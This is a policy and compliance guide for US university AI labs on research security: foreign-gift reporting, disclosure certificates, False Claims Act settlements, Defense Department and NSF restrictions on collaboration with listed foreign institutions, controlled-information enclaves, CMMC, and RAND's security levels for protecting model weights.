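NSF is also replacing its main rulebook. The 2024 edition remains in force with supplements, and the new edition was still a draft when FASEB submitted its *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) to the agency on November 24.

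### Reporting foreign money

Each year, universities that receive NSF money directly must report any source associated with a country of concern that gave them $50,000 or more between July 1 and June 30. A university with nothing to report must file a report saying so. NSF intends to publish most of the information.

The report covers donations made directly to the university, as well as money that goes to its foundation or reaches the university through an intermediary. Gifts include equipment time, samples and research data. If the university knows an individual donor's citizenship, NSF attributes the gift to that country, so a donation from a Chinese citizen living in Canada counts as Chinese.

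Tuition that a family pays for its own child is exempt from reporting, but a scholarship from a foreign source is not. If a Chinese scholarship fund pays $12,000 in tuition for each of five students in different departments, the university has received $60,000 from one source and must report it. A central office has to add up the payments because no single lab would see them all.

The Education Department's reporting requirement is older and covers every foreign country. Under section 117 of the Higher Education Act, universities report twice a year on any foreign source whose gifts and contracts total $250,000 or more in a calendar year. An April 2025 executive order called for stricter enforcement and, according to National Law Review, said compliance may be material to eligibility for federal grants. A university would report a $300,000 contract with a Chinese company to both NSF and the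 Education Department, but would report the same contract with a German company only to the Education Department.

### What the four agencies enforce

The table lists the rules in effect under agency notices issued by early 2026. The NIH talent program entry follows guidance from St. Cloud State University.

| Agency | Common disclosure forms | Talent program certificate | Training | Certificate for the research security program |
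|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | In use | With each proposal; yearly for lead investigators on awards since May 20, 2024 | Since December 2, 2025 | Pending |
| NIH | In use | With each proposal and yearly progress report | For applications due since late May 2026 | Pending |
| Energy | For funding calls published since January 1, 2026 | With each application | Since May 1, 2025 | Pending |
| Defense | In use, with differences between its offices | Usually in the disclosure forms; participation barred | No department-wide requirement announced by February 2026 | Pending |

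The Defense Department's research offices set many of their own terms. A professor funded by the Army Research Laboratory may need different forms from a colleague funded by DARPA, the department's advanced research agency, so both should read the funding announcement. If a university learns during a defense project that a senior researcher is in a malign program, it has five days to tell the department.

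### Liability for a false statement

Under the False Claims Act, "knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth as well as lying, but not an honest mistake. The government can collect three times its loss, which can equal everything it paid. It can also collect $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim, according to Mondaq's *What Nonprofits Receiving Federal Funds Need To Know*.

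Suppose a university draws a $600,000 grant in 12 payments after knowingly leaving out a professor's foreign salary. If a court treats the whole grant as the government's loss, triple damages come to $1.8 million. If it also treats every payment request as a false claim, penalties add about $172,000 to $343,000, bringing the total to around $2 million.

Stanford's $1.9 million settlement came to about $158,000 for each of the 12 faculty members, far below that rate. It resolved False Claims Act allegations without a finding of liability (UPI, October 2023).

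Ohio State's $2.1 million settlement of August 31, 2026, is more instructive because it shows how the information failed to reach the funding agencies. The government alleged that a professor had listed positions at Chinese universities and research organizations in annual reports to the department since at least 2014. The university did not pass this information on to NSF or NASA. It learned in 2019 that the professor was in a Thousand Talents program, investigated, and told the agencies in 2023. Ohio State denies the allegations, and a spokesperson said in Higher Ed Dive's *Ohio State University settles DOJ allegations for $2.1M* that the university had reported the affiliations voluntarily.

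The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* describes the whole sum as restitution and credits $215,369 that Ohio State had already repaid. It releases the university from claims of fraud, breach of contract, payment by mistake and unjust enrichment, but expressly preserves any liability under the False Claims Act, so Ohio State still risks triple damages. Ohio State had also paid $875,689 in an earlier case over a professor's foreign support, according to the Justice Department's *Ohio State University Pays Over $875,000 to Resolve Allegations*.

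Claims for payment by mistake and unjust enrichment do not require proof that anyone lied. A university that leaves something out in good faith has a strong defense against triple damages, but it may still have to repay the grant money.

### The example lab's forms

Suppose the lab's American professor applies to NSF again in late January 2027, under the current rulebook. The professor has an unpaid "guest researcher" title from the Chinese institute where their co-author works. A Chinese government scholarship pays the doctoral student's living costs. The lab has also accepted model weights from the company and will use them only in its defense project.

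| Form | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Biographical sketch | The professor's university post and the guest title; certificates on training and talent programs |
| Current and pending support | The existing NSF and Defense Department grants; the new proposal; the scholarship student's work in the lab; the company's weights |
| Cover sheet | The university's certificates on training, talent programs and Confucius Institutes |
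| Yearly certificate after the award | The professor's renewed statement on talent programs |

The student's scholarship is the easiest item to miss because the professor never receives the money and may think of it as the student's own business. But section 223 lists students as a form of support, and a foreign government is paying for someone who works on the professor's research. The university may also need to include any tuition the scholarship pays in its yearly report to NSF.

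The guest title is riskier. The professor may have told the department about it years ago and assume the grants office knows, which resembles what the government alleged at Ohio State. Under the talent program definition, an honorific title also counts as compensation, and the institute is in China. If the appointment letter requires guest researchers to recruit students for the institute's guest program, the arrangement may meet both parts of the test even if the professor has never recruited anyone. A professor who signs the certificate without rereading the letter could make a false statement in good faith.

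The training can also be out of date. If the professor took the course on January 20, 2026, and the university submits the proposal on January 28, 2027, the training is eight days past the 12-month limit.

The university can catch most omissions by comparing the forms with the professor's annual activity reports, travel records and appointment letters before it submits the proposal. It should also ask who pays each student and visitor. If it finds an omission after the award, NSF's current rules give it 30 days to report the undisclosed support. Ohio State waited about four years after learning of the talent program. A university that reports promptly can much more easily argue that the omission was a mistake.

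The Indian postdoc and the permanent resident born in Iran have nothing to sign unless the proposal names them as senior personnel. If it does, the permanent resident has to list an unpaid position in Tehran, as an American-born colleague would. Both are US persons under export rules, but that doesn't exempt them from disclosure. The postdoc would have to disclose a talent fellowship from the Indian government, but it could count as a malign foreign talent recruitment program only if its sponsor were based in a country of concern or named on the Section 1286 lists.

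NSF plans to add another certificate during fiscal year 2027, when its new rulebook takes effect. Under NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, senior personnel could not hold any position with a listed organization while they have an NSF award. The professor can disclose the guest title today and still apply, but would have to give it up once the ban takes effect.

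## Passing the agency's security review and screening foreign partners

An agency can reject a proposal on security grounds even if reviewers rate its science highly. Before making an award, agency staff compare the professor's disclosure forms with published papers, institute web pages and social media posts, looking for ties to organizations the government considers risky. The fundamental research exclusion does not exempt a project from this review.

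Until recently, agency staff could usually deal with a troubling tie by attaching conditions to the award. In 2026 the Defense Department stopped funding joint research with organizations on any of 13 federal lists, and NSF plans to do the same.

### The Defense Department's four factors

The Defense Department has reviewed fundamental research proposals under a common policy since June 2023 and revises the criteria every year. The current criteria are in the Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), issued on March 9. They took effect within 60 days, according to Northwestern University's *Department of War issues updated risk matrix for fundamental research*.

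The review begins after a program has selected a proposal for a possible award. It covers the people the university designates as essential to the project, normally the principal investigator and any co-investigators. Staff check each person against four factors.

| Factor | Findings that bar the award | Findings from the past five years that require mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign talent programs | The researcher is in a malign program now | The researcher, or a co-author on a scientific paper, has been in one |
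| Funding | None | The researcher received money from a country of concern or a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | None | The researcher filed a patent on US-funded work in a country of concern, or for an entity connected to one, before filing in the United States; filed first in another foreign country and did not disclose it; or shares a patent with someone at a listed entity |
| Entity lists | The project involves working with a listed entity or its employees, or funding them | The researcher, or a co-author on a scientific paper, has an affiliation with a listed entity |

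A professor who quits a malign program is therefore eligible again, but the department will require mitigation for the next five years.

Mitigation means any step that reduces the risk, such as giving up a foreign post. The matrix doesn't list steps to choose from, and program staff decide case by case what to require. Two professors with the same Chinese co-author could get different terms from the Army and the Navy. A January 7 memorandum may narrow such differences because it set up a department-wide repository of reviews, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The memo also ordered more yearly spot checks of awards and, where practicable, automated vetting.

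The biggest change from 2025 is in the number of lists. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* reports that it rose from four to 13, while the look-back period fell from ten years to five. A post that ended in 2018 no longer triggers mitigation, but the added lists mean that many more ties from the past five years do. The 13 include the Commerce Department's Entity List, the Treasury's main sanctions list, two Defense Department lists and a Homeland Security list concerned with forced labor.

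Staff use the lists current on the day of the review, so a paper from 2022 can require mitigation if the government listed a co-author's university in 2026.

The matrix defines an affiliation as a post with a foreign government or an entity connected to one. Unpaid, visiting and honorary posts count, but undergraduate and graduate study does not. Having studied at a listed Chinese university therefore does not give a postdoc an affiliation with it. A joint paper with a student there would not count either, but the student's supervisor, whose post would count as an affiliation, is usually a coauthor too.

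The department also forbids universities to use equipment from a listed entity on a project it funds. That rule would cover a server made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The matrix does not define equipment, so it is less clear whether the rule covers an open-weight model from a listed Chinese company. Weights are not equipment in the ordinary sense, but a lab that wants to build on such a model should get the program officer's answer in writing first.

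### NSF's TRUST framework

NSF reviews some proposals under a framework called TRUST, short for Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency. Keiser (2026), in *Protecting American Innovation*, her July testimony to a House committee, describes three areas of review, which amount to these questions:

- Do the researchers hold active posts or affiliations that raise concern?
- Are there signs that someone broke the disclosure rules or other requirements?
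- Could the research itself raise foreseeable national security problems?

The matrix has no equivalent of the last question, because all four of its factors concern people's ties. Suppose a team with no foreign connections proposes to train a model that finds and exploits software flaws without human help. The team would pass the Defense Department's review with no findings, while an NSF reviewer using TRUST would have a reason to consider the proposal more carefully.

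NSF began with quantum information proposals in fiscal year 2025 and added many programs in its technology directorate in fiscal 2026. If it has the resources, it expects to add other "critical research programs" from late fiscal 2027 (around summer 2027).

**TRUST does not yet cover AI proposals as a field.** An AI project may get a TRUST review if it is submitted to one of the technology directorate's programs, but most academic AI research gets its NSF money from the computing directorate, which Keiser did not mention. AI is an obvious candidate for the next phase, though she did not name it. NSF also uses analytical tools to check proposals in "key technology areas" for security issues, so it may compare an AI professor's forms with the published record even outside TRUST.

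Checks before an award appeal to the agency because problems found later affect projects it has already chosen and usually paid for in part. According to Keiser, NSF has suspended 72 awards and terminated 20 after investigations by its inspector general.

The Energy Department has its own review, run by a central office for research, technology and economic security that advises the programs making awards. The department can attach conditions to an award, or refuse it, because of an applicant's foreign ties.

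### The Section 1286 list and the funding ban

The list that matters most to universities is named after section 1286 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The latest version, in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, came out in July 2026 and names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran.

Many of the listed institutions are military academies that American AI labs would not consider as partners, but the list also includes Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Science and Technology of China and Moscow State University, all of which publish widely in computer science. The only part of Tsinghua University on the list is a center for security studies, and Peking University is not listed.

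The entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences is harder to apply. It names the academy "and select affiliates," then lists ten, including the Institute of Computing Technology. The list omits the academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing, which does a great deal of AI research. A cautious university would treat that institute as listed because the academy is, but the word "select" suggests that the department meant to leave some institutes out.

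The department says it has confirmed that the institutions on the list engage in activities that threaten national security. The list doesn't include reasons for individual entries, so a professor cannot tell from it whether Fudan's entry is related to machine learning.

For years, a place on the Section 1286 list was mainly a warning. *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations* (Braverman, Schroeder and Tom, 2026) explains that Congress then restricted funding through section 238 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 and section 215 of the act for 2026. Section 215 bars the department from using fiscal 2026 funds for fundamental research that a university conducts with a listed institution or its employees. An assistant secretary can waive the bar for a single grant or contract in the interests of national security.

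The other 12 lists come from department policy. The January memo barred fundamental research awards to companies on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, and the March matrix extended the ban on collaboration to all 13 lists. A future under secretary could drop the 12 without congressional approval. It is unclear whether the waiver covers them, because the matrix mentions it only in a note about section 215.

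### NSF's July 2026 notice

NSF announced on July 8 that it would bar the use of its money for joint work with entities on US restricted-party lists, saying that mitigation was "not sufficient" for these entities. The notice names 12 lists, according to RPI's *General Research Security Requirements*, the university's guidance to its researchers.

**The ban was not in force in early December 2026.** NSF tied it to the new version of its grant rules, due during fiscal year 2027. In July, Science magazine expected those rules on October 1, according to *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Instead, NSF published a second draft in late October and took comments until November 27. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, noted in its comments that the draft still contains the ban.

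NSF says it is aligning its policy with the Defense Department's, but the two policies treat a professor with ties to a listed institute in China differently.

| Tie to the listed institute | Defense Department, in effect | NSF, planned |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research described in the proposal | Barred | Barred |
| Unpaid post held now | Mitigation | Barred for the length of the award |
| Post that ended three years ago | Mitigation | Not covered |
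| Research money received now from the institute, if the Chinese government controls it | Mitigation | Barred for the length of the award |
| Earlier joint papers on other work | Mitigation | Not covered |

NSF's rules on a professor's current activities will be stricter than the Defense Department's, but the Defense Department is stricter about past ones. A professor funded by both has to satisfy the stricter rule in each case.

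*New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes a Science report that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions. That may overstate the ban's reach, given which universities the Section 1286 list omits. But the other lists add hundreds of names, and RPI warns researchers not to rely on memory or an internet search to tell which institutions are on them.

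NSF has also left open whether the ban will apply to existing grants. The law firm Steptoe says that agencies often apply new requirements only to new proposals and some continuations, but advises universities to review current awards anyway.

### The audit of 30 universities

On August 17 the Defense Department announced that it had ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organizations linked to renamed Confucius Institutes. Each university had to assess whether those ties exposed sensitive or export-controlled research and carry out a mitigation plan that included ending "problematic partnerships." The department wanted the results by August 31 and made future federal research funding depend on them.

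The department did not publish the names, but an official told the Associated Press that they included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*).

This order went well beyond the funding ban in Section 215, which concerns joint research that the department pays for. The audit also covered academic and financial ties, whoever paid for them, so it would have included a student exchange with Sichuan University that cost the Pentagon nothing. Braverman and colleagues advised the universities to find out what legal authority the department was relying on, and whether the demand came from the order itself or from the terms of an existing grant.

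The department announced on October 19 that all 30 had "fully mitigated" their ties with listed institutions. Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) names seven that the department praised for going "above and beyond," including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin.

The reported total of more than 80 "termination-related actions" comes to fewer than three per university. This number is hard to interpret because the release carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer does not separate research projects from exchange agreements, or listed partners from the unlisted ones that universities dropped as a precaution. The release also does not mention any case of stolen or misused research. The actions show that universities will cut ties quickly when their funding is at risk, but not how dangerous those ties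 were.

The department commended universities that did more than the minimum and warned that others were "on notice," which also gives administrators elsewhere a strong reason to end a relationship with any partner they are unsure about. Braverman and colleagues recommend a slower process in which the university classifies each tie by risk and records its reasons for keeping the ones it keeps.

### Bright lines and their critics

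Supporters of list-based bans argue that leaving the matter to universities failed. In *Moolenaar* (2026), the House Select Committee on China complains that most research universities would not adopt such a ban voluntarily, despite years of warnings, so protection depended on each campus's own policy. A year earlier, the committee had traced some 700 defense grants to papers written with Chinese partners, according to The Independent's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*. NSF also says that matching the Defense Department's approach will reduce paperwork.

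A better argument for lists is that they rely on information a grants office can get. The office can check a name in minutes, but it has no way of learning whether a professor in Harbin passes results to the military. Case-by-case review also creates an incentive to accept risk, because the program officer who decides how much is acceptable wants the research done.

The most practical objection concerns co-authorship. Hogan Lovells points out that modern papers can have many international authors, some of whom contributed very little. A professor who publishes 12 papers a year with six co-authors each has 360 author entries to check over five years, against 13 changing lists, and may never have met some of the co-authors.

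Under the Defense Department's matrix, co-authorship alone is not enough to deny funding. This protection is only partial, since Hogan Lovells reports that the department has already asked universities to explain such relationships and required a series of mitigation measures. Many professors will conclude that the easiest way to avoid conditions is to avoid Chinese co-authors, even those at institutions that aren't on any list.

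NSF's ban would go further for NSF-funded work. RPI tells its researchers to assume that co-authoring a paper from an NSF project with someone at a restricted entity counts as collaboration, and to ask before submitting such a paper.

Steptoe objects that NSF's notice **does not define "collaboration."** The word might cover visiting scholars, shared data or large projects with many institutions, and perhaps even the purchase of ordinary research tools. If a Fudan professor attends the lab's conference talk, suggests a fix for its training code and is thanked in the paper, it is hard to tell from the notice whether the lab has collaborated with Fudan.

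The Defense Department's matrix limits the term to research that the proposal identifies as work to be done with a listed entity or its employees, which plainly excludes a chance conversation. NSF has moved in the same direction. FASEB thanked it for adopting statutory definitions in the second draft, tying the ban to specific lists, and protecting conferences and exchanges that involve open and reciprocal sharing. If the final rules keep those changes, the talk will be safe. However, the Defense Department's definition does not clearly address a partner who joins after the award.

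The complaint about short deadlines concerns the August audit, which gave universities two weeks. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, also told the Associated Press that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She worried that universities would be blamed for partnerships formed before the list existed.

Two weeks is too short to examine a partnership properly, even if universities arguably had years of notice. Spreitzer said that the council helped develop the first list during President Trump's first term, and that most of its members had since moved away from research with those institutions. All 30 universities also satisfied the department in the end. But the version of the list they had to audit against was only a month old. Two weeks was enough time to cancel a partnership, which may help explain the precautionary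 terminations.

The government did not draw up these lists to protect university research. UCSF reminds its staff that the lists rest on different laws and serve different purposes. A company can be listed because of forced labor even if it has no interest in American laboratories. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, would not see this as a flaw, since he wants to keep federal money away from human rights abusers as well as security risks. That aim is defensible, but it makes the ban partly a sanction, so the number of ties it ends will overstate how much technology it protects.

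### Proposals for a government-wide ban

On May 19, Moolenaar introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), which would apply a similar ban to every federal agency. The bill went to the House science committee. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported that Moolenaar was still calling on Congress to pass it in mid-July. A Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, contains nearly the same prohibition.

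The House bill would settle the argument over what counts as collaboration by defining it broadly. Under a federal award, the term would include co-authorship, joint supervision of students, visiting appointments, and sharing data or software. Posting code on a public site probably wouldn't count, because it isn't shared with anyone in particular, but emailing it to a colleague at Fudan would. The ban would also cover any individual "associated with" a listed entity, a phrase the bill does not define.

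It names 14 lists and adds any others that the president or certain cabinet secretaries designate. Agency heads could grant waivers if national security required it, or if the work was essential to a clear scientific or public health purpose and could not reasonably be done without the partner. They would have to tell Congress within 30 days. The scientific ground for a waiver is more permissive than anything in section 215, and an agency could use it to keep, say, a joint influenza project.

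Even if the bill does not pass on its own, Congress could add its text to an annual defense act, as it did with the Defense Department's funding ban.

The White House could also act without new legislation. According to Global Times' account of Science's reporting, OMB's proposed rewrite of the common grant rules would prohibit collaboration with entire countries of concern. A university would then no longer need to check whether Peking University was on a list. Congress has blocked the rewrite only through December 11.

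### Scoring the example lab's investigator

Suppose the lab's professor wins a new Defense Department competition to extend the training method. The proposal includes no foreign partner, but the professor still has the unpaid guest title at the listed Chinese institute and has written four papers with a researcher there since 2022. That researcher holds a professorship under the Changjiang program, one of six talent programs the department names as threats to national security.

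| Factor | What the reviewer finds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programs | The co-author's professorship; the professor's guest title | Mitigation, but barred if the title comes with terms that make it a malign program, such as a duty to recruit |
| Funding | The Chinese government scholarship that supports the doctoral student | Uncertain, because the student receives the money but the professor reports it as support |
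| Patents | None | No mitigation |
| Entity lists | The guest title and the four papers | Mitigation for both |

The proposal can therefore go ahead with conditions. It would have failed if the professor had listed the co-author as an unpaid adviser, even as a courtesy. A salary from the institute could also have disqualified the proposal, because it might have made the professor an employee of a listed entity.

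The university should offer a plan before the department asks for one, since it knows the people and can suggest steps that the lab can live with. A plausible version would read:

1. The professor resigns the guest title in writing before the award begins and gives the university the institute's acknowledgment.
2. The professor gives the department a list of all joint papers from the past five years and one manuscript now under review. That manuscript can still appear, with the co-author's affiliation shown, because no defense money paid for the work.
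3. The professor begins no new joint research with the institute during the award.
4. Nobody at the institute has an account on the lab's computers or in the project's code repository.
5. The university reads the student's scholarship contract. If it obliges the student to report on the research to the sponsor, the university replaces the stipend and the student stays.
6. The export control office checks the authors of each project paper against the lists, and the professor reports on the whole plan in the yearly progress report.

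The third step is stricter than the funding ban, which would allow joint work on projects that the department does not pay for. But every new paper with the institute would require mitigation again at the next review, for another five years. The professor gives up a productive partnership, and the department gets little protection for published work, which the institute can read anyway. The department benefits mostly from the reduction in informal contact, through which unpublished know-how can travel.

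Resigning the title also prepares the professor for NSF's ban.

The university has to check the plan's wording carefully, because a careless condition could make the project lose its fundamental research exclusion. The plan above restricts the professor's partnerships but leaves the lab free to publish and to choose its own members. If the department instead demanded the right to approve papers, or asked the university to remove foreign nationals, the project would lose the exclusion.

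The fourth step comes closest to that line, so the university should write it as a rule about computer accounts and avoid any general promise to keep results from foreigners. If program staff want more, the university can cite NSDD-189, under which the government controls fundamental research by classifying it, and ask whether they intend to fund an open project.

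## Running restricted work on an open campus

Some projects cannot be open. A defense agency may supply data that it won't let the lab publish, or a company may lend a model on condition that nobody copies it. The university can turn the work down, or it can accept it and decide where it will be done and who may take part.

The simplest arrangement is an ordinary open lab, which accepts no restricted material. A lab can also stay open while accepting a few restricted inputs, such as a confidential document or model weights on a machine that only named people can use. A campus enclave is a separate computing and working environment with its own access rules. Universities usually build one for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that must be protected under set rules. A few universities run separate laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory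 and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL).

| Arrangement | Who may take part | What the lab may publish | Security | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open lab | Anyone the university admits or hires | Everything | Stops amateurs | Ordinary campus computing |
| Open lab with locked inputs | Everyone, but only named people see the inputs | Everything except the inputs and details taken from them | Somewhat better for the inputs | A dedicated machine and some staff time |
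| Campus enclave | People on an access list, sometimes only US persons | What the sponsor releases | Stops many professional attackers | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars, then permanent staff |
| Separate laboratory | Mostly US citizens, many with security clearances | Papers that pass a security review | The best of the four, especially on classified networks | Its own buildings, guards and management |

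Locking the inputs is the cheapest way to take on restricted material, and it works well when the inputs are secret but the results are not. It is poorly suited to research on the inner workings of a company's model, because most results of that research describe the model itself.

The basic rules for CUI limit access to people who need it for a lawful government purpose, whatever their nationality. But much defense CUI is also export-controlled or marked for Americans only, so an enclave's access list often excludes foreign students.

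Lincoln Laboratory and APL are far larger than anything a computer science department could set up. Each spends more than $1 billion a year, mostly on defense work, and employs thousands of full-time staff. They keep secrets well partly because they are not teaching institutions. Few doctoral students work there, so their universities get much less training and far fewer open papers from them than they would from campus labs of the same size.

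### Why some universities refuse

Stanford's research policy bars secret research and does not let a project exclude people because of their citizenship. MIT does classified research at Lincoln Laboratory rather than on its main campus. Both universities set these limits amid protests against military research during the Vietnam War. Stanford gave up the Stanford Research Institute in 1970, and MIT spun off its Instrumentation Laboratory, now Draper, in 1973.

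Doctoral students need dissertations that other people can read, and hiring committees cannot judge papers they are not allowed to see. Restricting participation by nationality also divides research groups whose members are supposed to learn from each other.

*EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes comments that EDUCAUSE, an association for university computing, sent to the Defense Department about its cybersecurity rules. The rules suit a company with a locked office much better than a university. Universities often do defense research in open buildings alongside teaching and other projects, and with partners at other institutions or in other countries.

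When a university refuses restricted work, the work usually goes ahead somewhere else, with fewer academics able to criticize it. In AI, a university that rejects every confidentiality condition cannot study the leading closed models from the inside. A more workable policy would allow restricted inputs and small secure enclaves but not let any student's degree depend on them. This would protect students, though it would still exclude foreign researchers from some projects.

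### What an enclave requires

Most defense contracts that involve CUI contain a cybersecurity clause, number 252.204-7012. It requires the university to follow a standard called NIST SP 800-171, whose second revision lists 110 security requirements. In practice the university does the following:

1. It works out which information is CUI and draws a boundary around every machine, room and person that will handle it.
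2. It writes a security plan explaining how it meets each requirement, and a schedule for fixing any it does not meet.
3. It keeps a list of who may enter and removes people when they leave the project.
4. It makes users log in with a second proof of identity, often to a remote desktop that stops them from copying files out.
5. Its staff monitor the logs and report any cyber incident to the department within 72 hours.
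6. It scores itself against the standard and files the score with the department.

Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* adds that a contractor must preserve images of affected systems after an incident and must pass the clause on to certain subcontractors.

AI work makes an enclave more expensive because the training has to happen inside it, which takes a rack of advanced chips rather than the secure desktop a historian with a restricted archive would need. A machine learning group cannot use the campus cluster unless the university brings it inside the boundary, which would put every other user under the same rules. The usual alternatives are to buy separate chips, which may sit idle between projects, or to rent from a cloud provider that meets federal standards.

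The best-known cost figures come from companies. The head of a five-person firm told a House subcommittee in November that the firm had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any fixes, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The head of the Small Business Administration put compliance costs at up to $600,000 in a statement carried by GovConWire. Both were arguing for lighter rules, so these figures are probably toward the high end for small firms. In 2024, the Defense Department estimated that a larger organization's assessment and yearly affirmations would cost about $118,000 over three years, excluding the security measures themselves.

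A university can spread the cost of an enclave over many projects. Suppose an enclave costs $400,000 to build and $250,000 a year to run. Over five years that comes to $1.65 million, or $550,000 per project if three projects use it and $110,000 if 15 do. A university with one small defense contract would do better to decline it or rent space in another university's enclave.

Cummings reports that managing and documenting compliance often costs universities more than the security measures themselves. EDUCAUSE represents the institutions that pay these costs, but the complaint is plausible because a security plan covering 110 requirements needs constant updating. That work also leaves staff less time to look for intruders.

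### The pause in certification

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because it did not trust contractors to score themselves. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains the levels most contractors meet. Level 1 requires basic safeguards for ordinary nonpublic contract information. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI) and follows NIST SP 800-171. Level 3 adds a government assessment for some of the most sensitive CUI.

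Contractors began assessing themselves under the program in November 2025. The department planned to start requiring Level 2 certification by outside assessors in applicable contracts on November 10, 2026, but it suspended that phase on July 13. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the department said the program's prohibitive costs were driving innovative companies out of defense work. A September 3 memo required contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts, and the pause was still in place at the November hearing. By then, a department task force had outlined short- and medium-term fixes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

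The security requirements still apply. The law firm Burr & Forman points out that the suspension affects only how the department checks compliance. A university working as a subcontractor may still need a certificate. In a summer survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, only 23.3 percent of main contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Redspin, the firm behind the survey, carries out certification assessments, so it has an interest in showing that demand has held up.

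More self-assessment would spare universities an audit but could increase their legal risk, because a wrong score can become a false claim. EDUCAUSE therefore asked for a safe harbor for organizations that follow published guidance and document their efforts. It also asked the department to stop adding CUI requirements to contracts that do not involve CUI. A witness at the November hearing said the department's task force had likewise concluded that marking CUI more clearly would do the most to reduce the number of companies that bear these costs.

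For an AI lab, the cheapest security measure is often to get the contracting officer's written determination that the project is fundamental research. Without it, the lab might build an expensive enclave only because an administrator left a standard clause in the contract.

NSF projects seldom involve controlled unclassified information (CUI), but Section 10339 of the CHIPS and Science Act gave NSF 180 days to plan, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, how to identify research areas that may involve CUI or classified information. The plan must also cover how NSF will vet its own staff and the researchers on its awards before they get access to such information.

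The section does not itself restrict any field. In 2024 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on security, told NSF that controls on broad areas of fundamental research would be impractical. NSF instead reviews individual proposals through TRUST, and Keiser described those reviews in July testimony without naming any field that NSF would treat as controlled. An AI lab with only an NSF grant therefore has no reason to build an enclave unless its award or a partner's data requires one.

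### The Penn State and Georgia Tech settlements

In October 2024 Penn State agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle False Claims Act allegations about 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2023 the university failed to put required security measures in place, gave misleading dates for when it would do so, and used an outside cloud service that did not meet Defense Department standards.

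In September 2025, Georgia Tech's research arm agreed to pay $875,000 in a case about a cybersecurity lab that worked for the Air Force and DARPA. The government said the lab went without antivirus software for years because the professor in charge objected to it, and that it had no security plan for part of that time. Georgia Tech had also filed a security score of 98 out of 110 for its whole campus. The government said this score described a system that did not exist, because the campus had no single network to score.

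Neither university admitted liability, and both said that no information had leaked. The government did not need to show a leak, because it alleged that the universities had failed to provide security it had paid for.

Georgia Tech also argued that the government had told it the work was fundamental research and needed no such protection. The case settled before a court could decide this. A ruling would have been useful because many universities believe defense officials apply these rules to open research by mistake. Until a court decides the question, a university that has signed the clause should assume it has to comply.

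Insiders brought both cases. The Penn State whistleblower, who had been chief information officer of the university's defense laboratory, received $250,000, or 20 percent of the settlement. The two at Georgia Tech, who had worked on its cybersecurity compliance, together received $201,250, or 23 percent. A university that files an inflated score is relying on employees who know it is wrong not to report it, even though the law pays them to do so.

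### What protecting frontier weights would take

NIST SP 800-171 was written for documents and other ordinary government information. The weights of a leading AI model are a more attractive target because a thief gets a finished product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

The research organization RAND (2024) proposed five security levels (SL) for such weights after interviewing 32 experts. It defines each level by the attackers a system at that level could probably stop.

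| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Effect on a university lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Second proof of identity at login; access logs | Small |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; tracking of every copy | No weights on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through a narrow software interface; NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent | Students cannot freely change code that touches the weights |
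| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no unauthorized devices | A separate, guarded facility |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | Close to a top-secret facility |

**A typical campus lab is at about SL1.** Most universities already have secure logins, access logs and a professional data center. But labs fall short of SL2 because students routinely copy weights to whichever machine is free, including their own, and nobody counts the copies. Even AI companies have sometimes stored weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI.

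A well-run enclave would probably reach RAND's SL2 and meet part of SL3. The NIST standard is only one item on RAND's long list for SL3, which also includes an insider threat program, elite outside teams hired to attack the system and a second independent layer of security. Insiders would be the hardest part for a university, because SL3 is supposed to stop a disgruntled employee and a campus gives new students considerable trust in their first week.

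A small lab has an advantage in limiting access to model weights. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could not secure its weights unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. A professor with three researchers is already well below that, as long as few campus computing staff can reach the server.

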